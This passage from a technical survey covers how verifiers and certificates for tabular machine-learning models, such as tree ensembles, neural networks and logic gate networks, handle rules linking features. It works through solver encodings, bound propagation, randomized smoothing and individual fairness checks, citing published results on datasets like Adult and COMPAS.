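Rescaling also hides the fact that ages are whole numbers, since $a'$ must now be a multiple of 1/73. The simplest solution is to keep $a$ as a whole-number variable, write all the rules in the original units, and add the equation $a' = (a-17)/73$ to connect it to the model. This keeps the rules readable, so mistakes are easier to spot.

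### The instalment formula

Seven of Lending Club's ten relations between features are nonlinear, and tests of newer models still use the same ten, for example in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). Nonlinear relations aren't always difficult to encode. One relation in TabularBench's documentation requires a loan's term to be 36 or 60 months, which can be written as a clause with two alternatives or as the equation $T = 36 + 24b$ with a 0/1 variable $b$.

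The instalment formula is harder to encode. For a fixed term, it is $I = L \cdot g(R)$, where $L$ is the loan amount and $g$ is a function of the interest rate $R$ alone. Both $L$ and $g(R)$ are variables, so their product is not linear.

TabularBench has an equality rule with an adjustable tolerance, which the instalment formula needs because of rounding. A tolerance of half a cent covers rounding the instalment to the nearest cent, but it may be too strict if the file also rounds the annual rate. If the rate is rounded to two decimals of a percent, the true rate can differ from the recorded one by up to 0.005 percentage points, which changes the instalment by about 2.4 cents for \$10,000 over 36 months at about 12% a year. A half-cent tolerance would then reject genuine loans, which makes the rule false. A five-cent tolerance would admit a few impossible loans, which would at most produce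 some spurious counterexamples.

A solver limited to linear arithmetic needs a relaxation of the formula, and the relaxation must contain every valid record. A straight line fitted through the middle of the data fails this test, because genuine loans lie on both sides of it. Upper and lower limits work better. Since $g$ rises with the interest rate, any 36-month loan at an annual rate between 12% and 13% satisfies

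$$0.0332\,L \;\le\; I \;\le\; 0.0338\,L.$$

The exact values at the two ends are about 0.03321 and 0.03369, so these limits leave some room for rounding. Both inequalities are linear because the only variables left are $L$ and $I$. For an \$11,000 loan, they allow instalments from \$365.20 to \$371.80 and exclude the impossible \$332.14 from the earlier example. They also allow \$370 at exactly 12%, although the correct instalment at that rate is \$365.36.

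A proof over this larger set covers every genuine loan in the rate band. The analyst has to check any counterexample against the exact formula. If it doesn't satisfy the formula, the analyst can cut the band in half and run the solver again. Each band needs its own 0/1 variable, so solving with more, narrower bands takes longer.

### Constraints that the encoding creates

Some constraints come from representing one quantity with several variables, rather than from facts about lending or families. A solver that lacks them will return combinations of those variables that don't correspond to any value of the quantity.

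One-hot encoding is the simplest case. A mixed-integer program can directly include the rule that the six relationship variables sum to 1. A SAT solver takes clauses rather than sums, so the rule becomes one clause requiring at least one of the six to be true and 15 clauses that each prevent a different pair from both being true.

*Thermometer encoding* does the same for numbers. It uses one bit for each of several thresholds, set to 1 if the feature's value is above that threshold. A value above only the first three of five thresholds becomes 11100. No value produces 10100, since a value above the third threshold is also above the second. The constraint is that each bit implies the one before it. For 20 bits, this takes 19 clauses and reduces about a million patterns to the 21 that are possible.

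Decision trees create the same problem when a solver uses a separate variable for each test in the trees. A value above 3 is also above 2, but two unrelated variables don't encode this. Suppose one tree adds 1 to a person's score if age is above 40 and subtracts 1 otherwise, while another subtracts 1 if age is above 30 and adds 1 otherwise. The total is 0 up to age 30, −2 from 31 to 40, and 0 above 40, but a solver without this ordering constraint will return a score of 2, for an impossible person who is over 40 and not over 30.

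*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) prevents this with $K - 1$ inequalities that order the $K$ thresholds on the same feature. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017), *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) and *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) use the same ordering. An SMT solver for linear arithmetic doesn't need these ordering constraints if the formula contains the threshold comparisons themselves rather than unrelated true/false variables. The ordering constraints are true by the definition of the encoding, so adding them cannot make a proof wrong.

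The details of the encoding affect both speed and which rules one can write. Parmentier and Vidal look for the smallest change to a record that changes its prediction. On the Adult dataset, with a forest of 100 trees, their encoding took 1.22 seconds per record on average, compared with 28.37 seconds for an older mixed-integer encoding that reached equally good solutions. Their inequalities had 18,330 nonzero coefficients, compared with 163,605 in the older encoding.

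*Optimization of Tree Ensembles* represents only where a feature's value lies among its thresholds. That is enough to compute a prediction, because a forest's output is constant between thresholds, but not to state a rule that compares two values, such as "open accounts never exceed total accounts". Parmentier and Vidal's encoding can also recover each value as a weighted sum of the threshold variables, so the rule can use those values.

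Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, avoid threshold variables altogether. They follow the paths through all the trees together and drop a combination of paths as soon as no input can take it, which rules out contradictions such as a person who is over 40 but not over 30. They found the method practical for up to 25 trees on data with few features, but the number of combinations grows quickly as trees or features are added.

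### A worked case: logic gate networks

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, combine these pieces for logic gate networks, which suit SAT solvers unusually well. Each neuron in such a network is a gate with two yes/no inputs and one yes/no output, such as "and" or "exclusive or", and training chooses which gate each neuron uses. The final layer has a block of outputs for each class, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most 1s. The network's *confidence* is that class's share of all the 1s in the final layer.

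Each gate turns into a few clauses. An "and" gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output $c$, for example, becomes

$$(\neg a \vee \neg b \vee c) \wedge (a \vee \neg c) \wedge (b \vee \neg c).$$

The properties compare two records. If the network is confident about one record, a sufficiently similar record must get the same prediction. For robustness, "similar" means the same categories and nearly the same numbers; for fairness, the two records must instead differ in a protected attribute. Without the confidence condition, global robustness would hold only for networks whose predictions depend on the categories alone, because a chain of small numerical steps connects any two records with the same categories, and the prediction could not change at any step.

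The full formula contains two copies of the network, one for each record, and these requirements:

1. Both records are *well-formed*, meaning that every category is a proper one-hot code and every number a proper thermometer code.
2. The records are similar. If numbers may differ by $\epsilon$ steps, bit $k$ of one thermometer code must imply bit $k - \epsilon$ of the other.
3. The network's confidence in the first record is above a threshold $\kappa$.
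4. The two predictions differ.

The formula has to count 1s to compare the classes, so Kresse and colleagues add a sorting circuit that moves the 1s in each block to the front. The position of the last 1 then gives the count. If the SAT solver finds the whole formula unsatisfiable, the network has the property.

They tested three-layer networks with 50 to 300 gates per layer on five tables: German Credit, Adult, Law School, the COMPAS criminal justice data, and a version of Adult with five income classes built from the newer records of Ding and colleagues. For two example networks (COMPAS with 300 gates per layer and German Credit with 50), every fairness query at a fixed threshold took less than ten seconds. They then searched for the lowest threshold at which each network is provably fair, with a limit of eight hours. The search succeeded for all networks except the German Credit ones with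 more than 100 gates per layer. Of those, they could verify only one, a network with 150 gates per layer, for gender.

German Credit has the fewest records (1,000) but the most features (16, compared with 7 for Adult). Each feature adds variables to the formula, while the number of records affects only training. Enlarging the last layer also raised solving times on Adult substantially, whereas enlarging the earlier layers made little difference.

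Kresse and colleagues also checked whether any input reaches the confidence threshold, because a proof is vacuous if none does. For robustness on Adult with differences of four or five steps, no input reached the threshold that the search had returned, so the proof was correct but vacuous.

The well-formedness condition ensures that a person has exactly one value in each column, but not that the values in different columns are compatible. In a table that includes relationship and sex, it allows a person to be listed as both "husband" and "female". The proofs are still valid, but the thresholds may be higher than necessary, because a single impossible pair can raise one.

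Adding the missing rules would be easy. "Husbands are male" takes two clauses, one for each record. Even "open accounts never exceed total accounts" can be approximated if both features share some thresholds. For example, if open accounts are above 10, total accounts must be above 10 too, and the same applies at every other shared threshold. This approximation misses violations that fall between two thresholds, but every valid record satisfies it, so the proofs remain correct.

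### Certificates for changes to the training data

Constraints can also describe which training data are possible. A health survey, for instance, has missing answers, and some people make themselves sound healthier than they are. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) certifies that a prediction would be the same whichever permitted version of the data the model was trained on.

They write a whole training step as one program that covers the network's calculation, its error, the correction to each weight and the new weights. The changed data and the weights are both variables, and training multiplies them together, so the program is *bilinear* rather than linear. The solver finds the lowest and highest possible value of each weight after the step, and the next step starts from these ranges. The ranges include every combination of weights that a permitted dataset could produce,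 so the certificate is sound, though they may also include combinations that no permitted dataset would produce.

Solving for a whole step at once gives tighter ranges than following each number separately. In one of their examples, two inputs range from 0 to 2, and the network subtracts the ReLU of their sum from the ReLU of their difference. Bounding these two terms separately gives ranges of 0 to 4 and 0 to 2, which put the result between −4 and 2. The true maximum is 0, because the difference of two non-negative numbers is never larger than their sum.

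Lorenz and colleagues applied the method to 714 responses from the National Poll on Healthy Aging, a survey of Americans over 50. The network uses 14 categorical features to predict how often a person sees a doctor. They tried three sets of permitted changes:

| Permitted change to the training data | Predictions certified |
|---|---|
| A missing mental-health answer could be any valid answer | 98.6% |
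| Any missing answer could be any valid answer | 95.8% |
| A mental-health rating could be one step worse than reported | 91.5% |

The first two use the one-hot constraint directly, representing the unknown answer as a set of 0/1 variables that sum to 1. The third allows only the variables for the reported rating and the next worse one to be 1. An ordinary box around the original data could not express either condition.

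The test set was a tenth of the data, and the percentages are consistent with 70, 68 and 65 people out of 71. The model was also weak, with 56.3% accuracy before any changes, and a prediction certified as stable can still be wrong. The constraint language would allow rules between features, such as a link between employment and age, but all three experiments change each answer independently.

The method is limited to very small networks for now. One pass through a toy dataset of 100 points took 0.75 seconds for a network with 27 weights and 27.7 seconds for one with 152.

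### When extra rules help and when they hurt

An extra rule speeds up a solver when it lets the solver fix more variables from those already set. Once "husband" is set to 1, the clauses above force "married" to 1 and "female" to 0, so the solver doesn't have to explore the alternatives. Rules that narrow numerical ranges help in a similar way, because a narrower range can keep a ReLU's input positive, and the ReLU then no longer needs its switch. Lorenz and colleagues counted the cases that Gurobi explored in two training steps with 100 records each. Gurobi explored 116 cases when each feature could change by 0.01 and 174,552 when each could change by 0.1.

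But the solver also has to process every rule, including those that never exclude anything relevant. Yu and colleagues measured both effects with their mined rules. For two-valued neural networks, the average time to find a set of features that settles a prediction fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds. For boosted trees it barely changed, from 80 to 82. Finding a set of features whose change could alter the prediction became slower, with the average for boosted trees rising from 97 to 151 milliseconds. Part of the difference comes from the number of queries rather than the solver's speed, because rules make the first kind of set smaller and the second kind larger.

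Both kinds of explanation also took longer to compute for boosted trees when there were more rules. Yu and colleagues found this by repeating the experiment with rules from Eclat, an older mining program that cannot express "not" and therefore needs several rules where their own program needs one.

Rules that add variables tend to slow the solver more. When Parmentier and Vidal added a second forest to keep their answers away from unusual records, the average time rose from 0.75 to 1.82 seconds on Adult and from 0.36 to 1.81 seconds on phishing data.

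A rule can also slow a solver down by removing an easy counterexample. In the earlier model that penalises female husbands, a solver without the sex rule can stop as soon as it finds that counterexample. With the rule, it must exclude all five other neighbours as counterexamples before it can report a proof. In Kresse and colleagues' networks, solving times similarly rose as the confidence threshold approached the point at which counterexamples disappear.

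## Verifiers and certificates that treat features as independent

An exact encoding can include many kinds of rules, but the solver may need a separate binary variable for every unit of a network. Many neural network verifiers therefore start with a faster calculation, which takes an interval for each feature and computes a range certain to contain the output for every combination of values in those intervals. This calculation is fast because it lets each feature vary independently, so it ignores every rule that connects one feature to another.

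### Bounds over a box

Take a small network with two inputs, a person's age $a$ and years of schooling $e$. Both are divided by 100, so they lie between 0 and 1 and keep the same unit. The network has two ReLU units and computes

$$m = \text{ReLU}(a - e) - \text{ReLU}(e - a) + 0.1.$$

The property holds wherever the *margin* $m$ is positive. One of the two units is always zero, so the formula simplifies to $m = a - e + 0.1$, but a verifier processes the units one at a time.

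*Interval arithmetic* starts with the ranges of the inputs and computes the range of each later quantity. Here $a - e$ lies between −1 and 1, so the output of the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU has the same output range, so $m$ lies between −0.9 and 1.1. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, describe how to use such a range to check a property. If the lower end is above zero, the property holds on the whole box. If the upper end is below zero, every point in the box is a counterexample. The method is incomplete because a range that includes zero doesn't show whether the property holds.

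The ranges also get looser from layer to layer, which *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) attributes to interval arithmetic ignoring the relations between units.

*Linear bound propagation* preserves more of these relations. It works backwards from the output to the inputs, as *Verified SHAP* (2026) explains, and produces two linear functions of the inputs, one that is never above the output and one that is never below it. To get there, it replaces each ReLU by straight lines. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between −1 and 1, its output is at least $\alpha z$, for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and at most $\tfrac12(z+1)$. With $\alpha = 0$ for the first ReLU and the upper line for the second, the example becomes

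$$m \;\ge\; 0 - \tfrac12(e - a + 1) + 0.1 \;=\; \tfrac12(a - e) - 0.4.$$

The last step is to find the lowest value of this linear function on the box by setting each feature to whichever end of its interval makes the function smaller. That means $a = 0$ and $e = 1$, which gives −0.9 again.

When the bound is inconclusive, *branch and bound* cuts the box in two and bounds each half. It drops the parts it has proved and keeps cutting the rest. Some verifiers split on a ReLU instead, with one case for positive input and one for negative. With $U$ undecided ReLUs there can be $2^U$ cases.

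Splitting cannot prove this property on the square, because it is false at $a = 0$, $e = 1$. The verifier returns this point, a newborn with 100 years of schooling, as a counterexample. The margin is negative on about 40% of the square, and every point there has more years of schooling than years of age.

### What a box leaves out

The rule $e \le a$ reduces the square to a triangle with half its area. The smallest box that contains the triangle is still the whole square, since age and schooling can each take any value from 0 to 1. A box is defined only by the lowest and highest value of each feature, so it cannot represent a rule that leaves those values unchanged.

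Treating features as independent loosens bounds more when the features are one-hot encoded. Suppose a linear bound gives the six relationship features the weights 0.6, 0.5, −0.2, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.4. If each feature can range independently from 0 to 1, the lowest total is −1.2, reached by setting all four features with negative weights to 1. A real person has only one relationship value, so the true minimum is −0.4.

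This loss is easy to avoid. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) represents the one-hot inputs for each categorical column by a *simplex*, the set of non-negative values that sum to 1. The lowest value of a linear function on a simplex is its smallest weight, so the verifier takes the smallest weight in each column rather than adding up all the negative ones.

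### A domain that tracks categories

Verifiers based on *abstract interpretation*, a technique from program analysis, represent a set of inputs by a simpler set that contains it. The simpler sets come from a family called an *abstract domain*. The tree verifier Silva uses the domain of boxes because the conditions for reaching a leaf of a decision tree, such as "age above 40" and "hours at most 50", also describe a box. Silva can therefore determine exactly whether any point in the input box reaches that leaf. For a forest, it puts the trees one after another and searches for two inputs in the box with different predictions.

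With numeric features, this method is both sound and complete for boxes. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, point out that one-hot encoding destroys completeness. Their example is a forest of two trees that read a colour, white or black, encoded as two 0/1 features. The trees vote for label A or label B:

| White | Black | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Valid record? |
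|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | A | yes |
| 0 | 1 | B | B | yes |
| 0 | 0 | B | A | no |
| 1 | 1 | A | B | no |

Ranzato and colleagues say that Silva wrongly calls the forest unstable for a white person because of the tie at (0, 0). That point is impossible, but the forest does depend on colour. It gives A to white people and B to black people, so a genuine counterexample remains when the impossible points are removed. The alarm would be false if we swapped the labels in tree 2 and added a third tree that always votes A. Both valid records would then get two of the three votes for A, while (0, 0) would get two for B.

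To avoid false alarms from invalid codes, Silva combines the box domain with a second domain for each categorical column that allows only valid one-hot codes. For a column with two categories, it then considers only (1, 0) and (0, 1). *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) uses a weaker condition, which rules out regions where two categories of a column are both 1. This condition still allows (0, 0), a person with no category, which can cause a false alarm.

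The extra domain takes little compute. On Adult, which has 103 features after encoding, Silva took an average of 0.03 milliseconds per person to check a random forest with 1,427 leaves. When only gender could change, the prediction stayed the same for 91.7% of the test records.

The domain keeps each column valid but does not link the columns. When only sex changes, a male husband is compared only with a female husband. Some of the failures among the other 8.3% may therefore be spurious. A domain that lists the valid pairs of sex and relationship would remove these spurious failures, and Silva accepts any domain that contains every input in question.

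Relations between numbers need a different domain. *Octagons* can represent limits on the sum or difference of two quantities, such as $e \le a$ or "open accounts never exceed total accounts". *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* uses such limits for pairs of units inside a network, which tightens the bounds but takes more computation. Octagons cannot represent the instalment formula. They also cannot represent $20e' \le 17 + 73a'$, the rule about schooling and age after each feature is rescaled separately, because the two features have different coefficients.

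### Adding a multiple of the violation

A verifier can keep its box and still use a rule by changing the function it bounds. The rule takes the form $v(\mathbf{x}) \le 0$, so a positive $v$ measures how badly a record violates it. The verifier then minimises $m + \lambda v$ over the whole box instead of $m$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is a chosen number called a *multiplier*.

For a valid record, $\lambda v$ is zero or negative, so $m$ is at least $m + \lambda v$. The minimum of $m + \lambda v$ on the box is therefore a lower bound on the margin of every valid record:

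$$\min_{\text{valid records}} m \;\ge\; \min_{\text{box}}\,(m + \lambda v).$$

Invalid records stay in the box, but the added term raises their values so that they no longer determine the minimum.

In the example, $v = e - a$, and

$$m + \lambda v = (1 - \lambda)(a - e) + 0.1.$$

Since $a - e$ ranges from −1 to 1 on the square, the minimum is $0.1 - |1 - \lambda|$. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the old bound, −0.9. It rises to −0.4 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and to 0.1 at $\lambda = 1$, which proves the property, then falls back to −0.9 at $\lambda = 2$. Every $\lambda \ge 0$ gives a valid bound, so a poor multiplier wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

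The same method works for the model that penalises women and husbands separately. Its score is $3 - 2f - 2h$, where $f$ is 1 for a woman and $h$ is 1 for a husband, and its minimum on the box is −1. The rule against female husbands is $f + h - 1 \le 0$. With $\lambda = 2$, the sum is

$$3 - 2f - 2h + 2(f + h - 1) = 1,$$

so the score of every valid record is at least 1.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, prove that for a linear function and one linear constraint, the best multiplier $\lambda$ gives the exact minimum over the part of the box that satisfies the constraint. The bound is piecewise linear in $\lambda$, and its slope changes only where the coefficient of some feature changes sign. The program sorts those values of $\lambda$ and picks the one where the bound stops rising. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time and can stop at any point.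 In their test on one difficult problem, one round on a graphics processor took 0.0028 seconds. The solver Gurobi, limited to ten steps, took 2.47 seconds and had about the same average error.

The minimum is exact over all real-valued points in the box, which can include fractions that no record contains. Suppose three 0/1 features stand for three categories, and the rules require only that each pair sum to at most 1, so that no two are both 1. The point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) satisfies every pairwise rule, so the best upper bound on the sum of the features is 1.5. The single rule that all three sum to 1 gives the correct bound of 1. Two sets of rules that mean the same for valid records can therefore give bounds that are not equally tight.

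The rule's effect also depends on where in the network the verifier uses it. The linear bound from earlier was $m \ge \tfrac12(a - e) - 0.4$. Applying the rule only to this final bound raises the minimum from −0.9 to just −0.4, because the straight lines that replaced the ReLUs are too loose. But the rule can also tighten the bounds on each ReLU's input. Since $e \le a$, the input of the first ReLU is never negative, and the input of the second is never positive. The first ReLU then passes its input through unchanged, the second always outputs 0, and neither needs a straight-line approximation. The margin is exactly $a - e + 0.1$, so its lower bound is 0.1. Clip-and-Verify is designed mainly to tighten bounds at the hidden layers, rather than only at the output.

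### Shrinking the box

Zhou and colleagues call the multiplier method *complete clipping*. Their alternative, *relaxed clipping*, takes less computation and uses a constraint to shrink the box. To find a new limit for one feature, it sets every other feature to the value in the box that loosens the constraint most. With $e \le a$, schooling can be at most the highest age in the box, and age must be at least the lowest schooling.

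On the unit square, this changes nothing, because the highest age is 1 and the lowest schooling is 0. It helps only after the verifier splits the square. Splitting age at 0.5 limits schooling to at most 0.5 in the younger half, and the bound on the margin is then −0.4 in both halves. Splitting age into $n$ equal strips gives a bound of $0.1 - 1/n$, so repeated halving proves the property with 16 strips, whereas the multiplier needed one calculation on the whole square.

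The method has the same limitation around a real borrower. If a borrower has 9 open accounts out of 10 and each number can change by up to 2, open accounts range from 7 to 11 and total accounts from 8 to 12. This box contains impossible borrowers with 11 open accounts out of 8, but the rule that open accounts never exceed total accounts does not tighten any of the four limits. The first cut never helps when the original record is valid and both numbers can change by the same amount, because each limit for open accounts is then no higher than the corresponding limit for total accounts.

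One-hot rules become useful as soon as the verifier splits on a category. Once Husband is 1, the other five relationship features must be 0. Boetius and colleagues use this in their splitting procedure, which makes one box for the chosen category and another for the rest. After the last category, the program discards the remaining box, in which every feature is 0. Splitting on every value of relationship, sex and education produces up to 192 boxes, but the verifier can then discard any box whose combination of categories breaks a rule.

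Clip-and-Verify takes its constraints from the verification itself and was not built for rules about features. If a linear bound proves the property on part of a box, the program cuts that part away, and if it splits on a ReLU, the sign of the ReLU's input becomes another constraint. Zhou and colleagues tested it on networks for control systems, computer systems and images. On one control benchmark, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, and shortened the total time from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, it halved the number of subproblems but took almost twice as long. Three harder control tasks came closest to having an input rule, since the property had to hold only on part of a large box, near a level set of a function that describes the system's stability. None of the tests used a table with rules between its columns.

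The algorithm accepts linear constraints from any source, so an analyst could supply a feature rule such as "open accounts never exceed total accounts" in the same form. The proof would then depend on that rule being true, whereas cutting away a region that the program has already verified requires no outside assumption. The program also counts a box as verified if no point in it satisfies the constraints. This is correct when two ReLU conditions contradict each other, but the proof is vacuous when the contradiction is between two feature rules.

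Shrinking a box exactly under many constraints can be slow and may not be worth the time. *Out of the Shadows* (2025), which also tightens boxes with linear constraints, compared exact limits with a quick approximation. Both versions verified every test case, but the exact version took 823.3 seconds on average and the approximate version took 1.0 second.

### Folding the rule into the property

Instead of restricting the inputs, an analyst can weaken the property. "Every valid record has a positive margin" means the same as "every point in the box is either invalid or has a positive margin". With the rule $v \le 0$, a point is invalid when $v > 0$, so the verifier has to prove

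$$\max(m, v) > 0 \quad \text{on the whole box.}$$

With several rules, a record is invalid if it violates any of them, so the function becomes $\max(m, v_1, v_2, \ldots)$. The maximum stands for "or" because it is positive when at least one of its parts is. A record violates a rule with alternatives, such as "no doctorate, or at least 24 years old", only if it fails both alternatives. This calls for a minimum, which stands for "and" because it is positive only when all its parts are. If $d$ is 1 for people with a doctorate and 0 for everyone else, the violation is $\min(d,\, 24 - \text{age})$, which is positive only for people under 24 with a doctorate.

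Zhou and colleagues describe how a verifier adds such minimums and maximums to a network as extra layers, in their case to combine conditions on the outputs. Boetius and colleagues let the added function read the inputs too, which a feature rule requires. Their function may include multiplication, division and monotone functions such as ReLU. That is enough for the instalment formula at a fixed loan term, which is nonlinear and would not fit the linear constraints of Clip-and-Verify. (Other methods put a layer in front of the network that repairs invalid inputs.)

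In the running example, the folded function is $\max(a - e + 0.1,\; e - a)$. Its lowest value on the square is 0.05, where schooling exceeds age by 0.05, so the property is true. The kind of bound determines whether a verifier can prove this without splitting the square. Interval arithmetic computes separate lower bounds for the two parts, −0.9 and −1, which show only that the maximum is at least −0.9. To prove the property, it has to split the square near the diagonal into pieces as small as 1/16 by 1/32.

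Linear bounds can prove it at once. A maximum is never less than a weighted average of its parts, and the plain average here is

$$\tfrac12(a - e + 0.1) + \tfrac12(e - a) = 0.05.$$

This is the multiplier bound $m + \lambda v$ at $\lambda = 1$, divided by 2. A verifier can find the weights automatically by writing the maximum as $v + \text{ReLU}(m - v)$ and replacing the ReLU with the lower line of slope $\alpha$, which gives $m$ weight $\alpha$ and $v$ weight $1 - \alpha$. A slope of 0 gives a bound of −1 and a slope of 1 gives −0.9, but a verifier that optimises its slopes can reach a slope of one half and complete the proof.

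Folding thus works with any verifier that supports the extra layers and can connect them to the inputs. But the rule does not tighten the earlier bounds, so the ReLUs inside the network keep their loose ranges from the full box. An analyst with linear rules would do better to apply them both in the extra layers and when computing the earlier bounds.

### Certificates from noise

*Randomized smoothing* produces a certificate using only the model's predictions. It adds random noise separately to many copies of a record, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common prediction. The resulting *smoothed model* changes its predictions more gradually than the original. The noisy copies of two nearby records overlap heavily, so the predictions on them cannot differ by much overall.

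For numeric features, the usual noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, added to each feature independently. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies gets the winning prediction, with $p$ above one half, the smoothed model's prediction stays the same within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The distance is the ordinary straight-line one. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is about 0.64. Since $p$ comes from a sample, the program uses a cautious lower estimate, and the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. It applies only to the smoothed model, so that is the model the lender has to use.

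Independent noise produces many invalid records. For the borrower with 9 open accounts out of 10, adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each number gives more open accounts than total accounts in about 36% of the copies. This rises to half if all of the borrower's accounts are open. Strictly, every copy is invalid because the noise makes the counts fractional. Rounding would fix that but leave most of the impossible pairs in place.

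Categorical features have the same problem. Suppose the noise redraws each category with 25% probability, choosing uniformly from the column's values. About 10% of the noisy copies of a male husband will then be female husbands, and almost 4% will be male wives.

The certificate remains sound, but its radius is smaller than necessary because the guarantee must also hold for neighbours that cannot exist. A second problem is that the vote includes impossible copies of the input, so part of the decision about a real person depends on how the original model handles combinations that hardly ever appeared in its training data. Solvers and bound-based verifiers don't have this second problem, because they leave the model unchanged.

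### Numbers and categories together

Adult has both kinds of features, and *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) gave the first certificates that cover both at once. A *decision stump* is a tree with a single test, so an ensemble of stumps adds up one contribution from each feature. If the noise is independent across features, so are these contributions, and the program can combine their distributions one feature at a time to calculate $p$ exactly. It therefore needs no sampling, and the certificate holds with certainty. This calculation would not work if the noise had to follow rules that relate the numbers to each other.

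The method adds noise only to the numeric features. For the categorical features, it computes the worst case by finding the most harmful change in each column and adding up the largest of these, counting as many changes as the attacker may make. The table reports balanced certified accuracy for Adult, which is the share of people whose prediction is both correct and certified, averaged over the two income classes.

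| Categories changed | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 53.9% | 34.3% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 37.5% | 21.5% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 36.7% | 24.1% | 10.3% | 5.7% |

Choosing the worst change in each column separately can produce an invalid record. The model that penalises women and husbands is a sum of two stumps. For an unmarried man whose record may change in two categories, the method would combine "female" with "husband", compute a score of −1 and issue no certificate, even though the lowest score among valid records is 1. Searching only the valid combinations of categories would fix this for a model of this kind, and might recover some of the accuracy lost in the lower rows.

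Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, extend joint certificates to any model by adding noise to the categories as well. They show that one cannot simply combine a certificate for the numbers with another for the categories, because an attacker who stays within both limits can still change the prediction by using them together. Their calculation treats the two kinds of noise as one:

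1. Estimate $p$, the share of noisy copies of the original record that get its prediction.
2. Choose a permitted change to the record. For each possible noisy copy $\mathbf{z}$, compute the ratio $\gamma(\mathbf{z})$ of its probability after the change to its probability before. This is the ratio for the categories times the ratio for the numbers.
3. Imagine the least robust model that agrees with $p$. It gives the original prediction only to copies with $\gamma(\mathbf{z}) \le t$, where $t$ makes their total probability before the change equal to $p$.
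4. Compute the probability of those same copies after the change. If it stays above the decision threshold for every permitted change, the prediction is certified.

Most of the paper concerns filters for harmful combinations of text and images, and Delattre and colleagues describe their experiment on Adult as a "sanity check". They used a linear model with standardised numeric features and one-hot categories. They certified more than 30% of people as correctly classified up to a radius of 1.9 with no category changed, but could certify nobody beyond a radius of 0.75 with two categories changed.

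The radii are in standard deviations. Ranzato and colleagues equate 0.3 standard deviations of age in Adult with 3.95 years, so a radius of 1.9 would allow age to change by about 25 years if no other feature changed, and a radius of 0.75 would allow about 10. These are large changes, but the 30% is less impressive than it looks. About three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone has a certified accuracy of about 75% at every radius.

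Delattre and colleagues used no rules between features, but their theorem allows some. It requires the noise on the categories to be independent of the noise on the numbers, but not the categories to be independent of one another. The program could therefore draw sex and relationship together from the valid pairs and never produce a female husband. It would then have to repeat the calculation for each valid change of categories, because the shortcut that depends only on how many categories change would no longer apply. The theorem does not allow a minimum age for a doctorate, since that rule connects a category to a number. It also does not allow the rule about open and total accounts, because Gaussian noise always makes some copies break it.

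## Fairness checks that compare two versions of a person

A robustness certificate starts from one record and covers small changes to it. The usual formal test for discrimination compares pairs of records across the whole table. *Individual fairness*, in the form most verifiers use, means that two people who differ only in a protected feature, such as sex or race, get the same decision. Let $f$ be the model, $s$ the protected feature and $\mathbf{n}$ all the other features. The model is individually fair if

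$$f(s, \mathbf{n}) = f(s', \mathbf{n}) \qquad \text{for every } \mathbf{n} \text{ and all } s, s'.$$

The record with $s'$ is the *counterpart* of the record with $s$. Input constraints cause more problems in these fairness checks than in robustness proofs, because the test changes one feature and holds the others fixed, even those that normally change with it.

### Two copies of one model

A single run of a model cannot show that it is unfair, so the verifier has to reason about two runs at once. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, give an SMT solver two copies of the network, each with its own input variables, and ask for values that meet four conditions:

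1. Every feature of both records lies within its permitted range.
2. The unprotected features of the two records are equal.
3. The protected features differ.
4. The two outputs fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

Any solution is a pair of people whom the model treats differently. If the solver finds that there is none, the model is fair on the whole domain.

Biswas and Rajan also allow a tolerance, so that two people still count as similar if, say, their ages differ by up to five years. This makes the property stronger, since it covers more pairs while still including the exact matches. It also brings back the problem with global robustness, because any model whose prediction ever changes with age will fail.

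Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, avoid this with the confidence threshold that Kresse and colleagues later used for logic gate networks. Their property is

$$\text{similar}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}') \,\wedge\, \text{conf}(\mathbf{x}) > \kappa \;\Longrightarrow\; f(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x}'),$$

where $\text{conf}(\mathbf{x})$ is the probability that the network assigns to its own prediction and $\kappa$ is the threshold. Only the first record has to pass it.

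The probabilities come from softmax, which contains exponentials. Athavale and colleagues used the verifier Marabou, which accepts only functions made of straight-line pieces, so they approximated softmax with such a function. With three classes, the approximation can be off by about 0.17 in confidence, so they lowered the query's confidence threshold by that amount to keep the proof sound. For a three-class network trained on the COMPAS criminal justice data, they proved fairness with respect to ethnicity above a confidence of 0.999, which took almost three hours. They also found a counterexample with a true confidence of 0.969, so whether the network is fair between those two values remains unknown.

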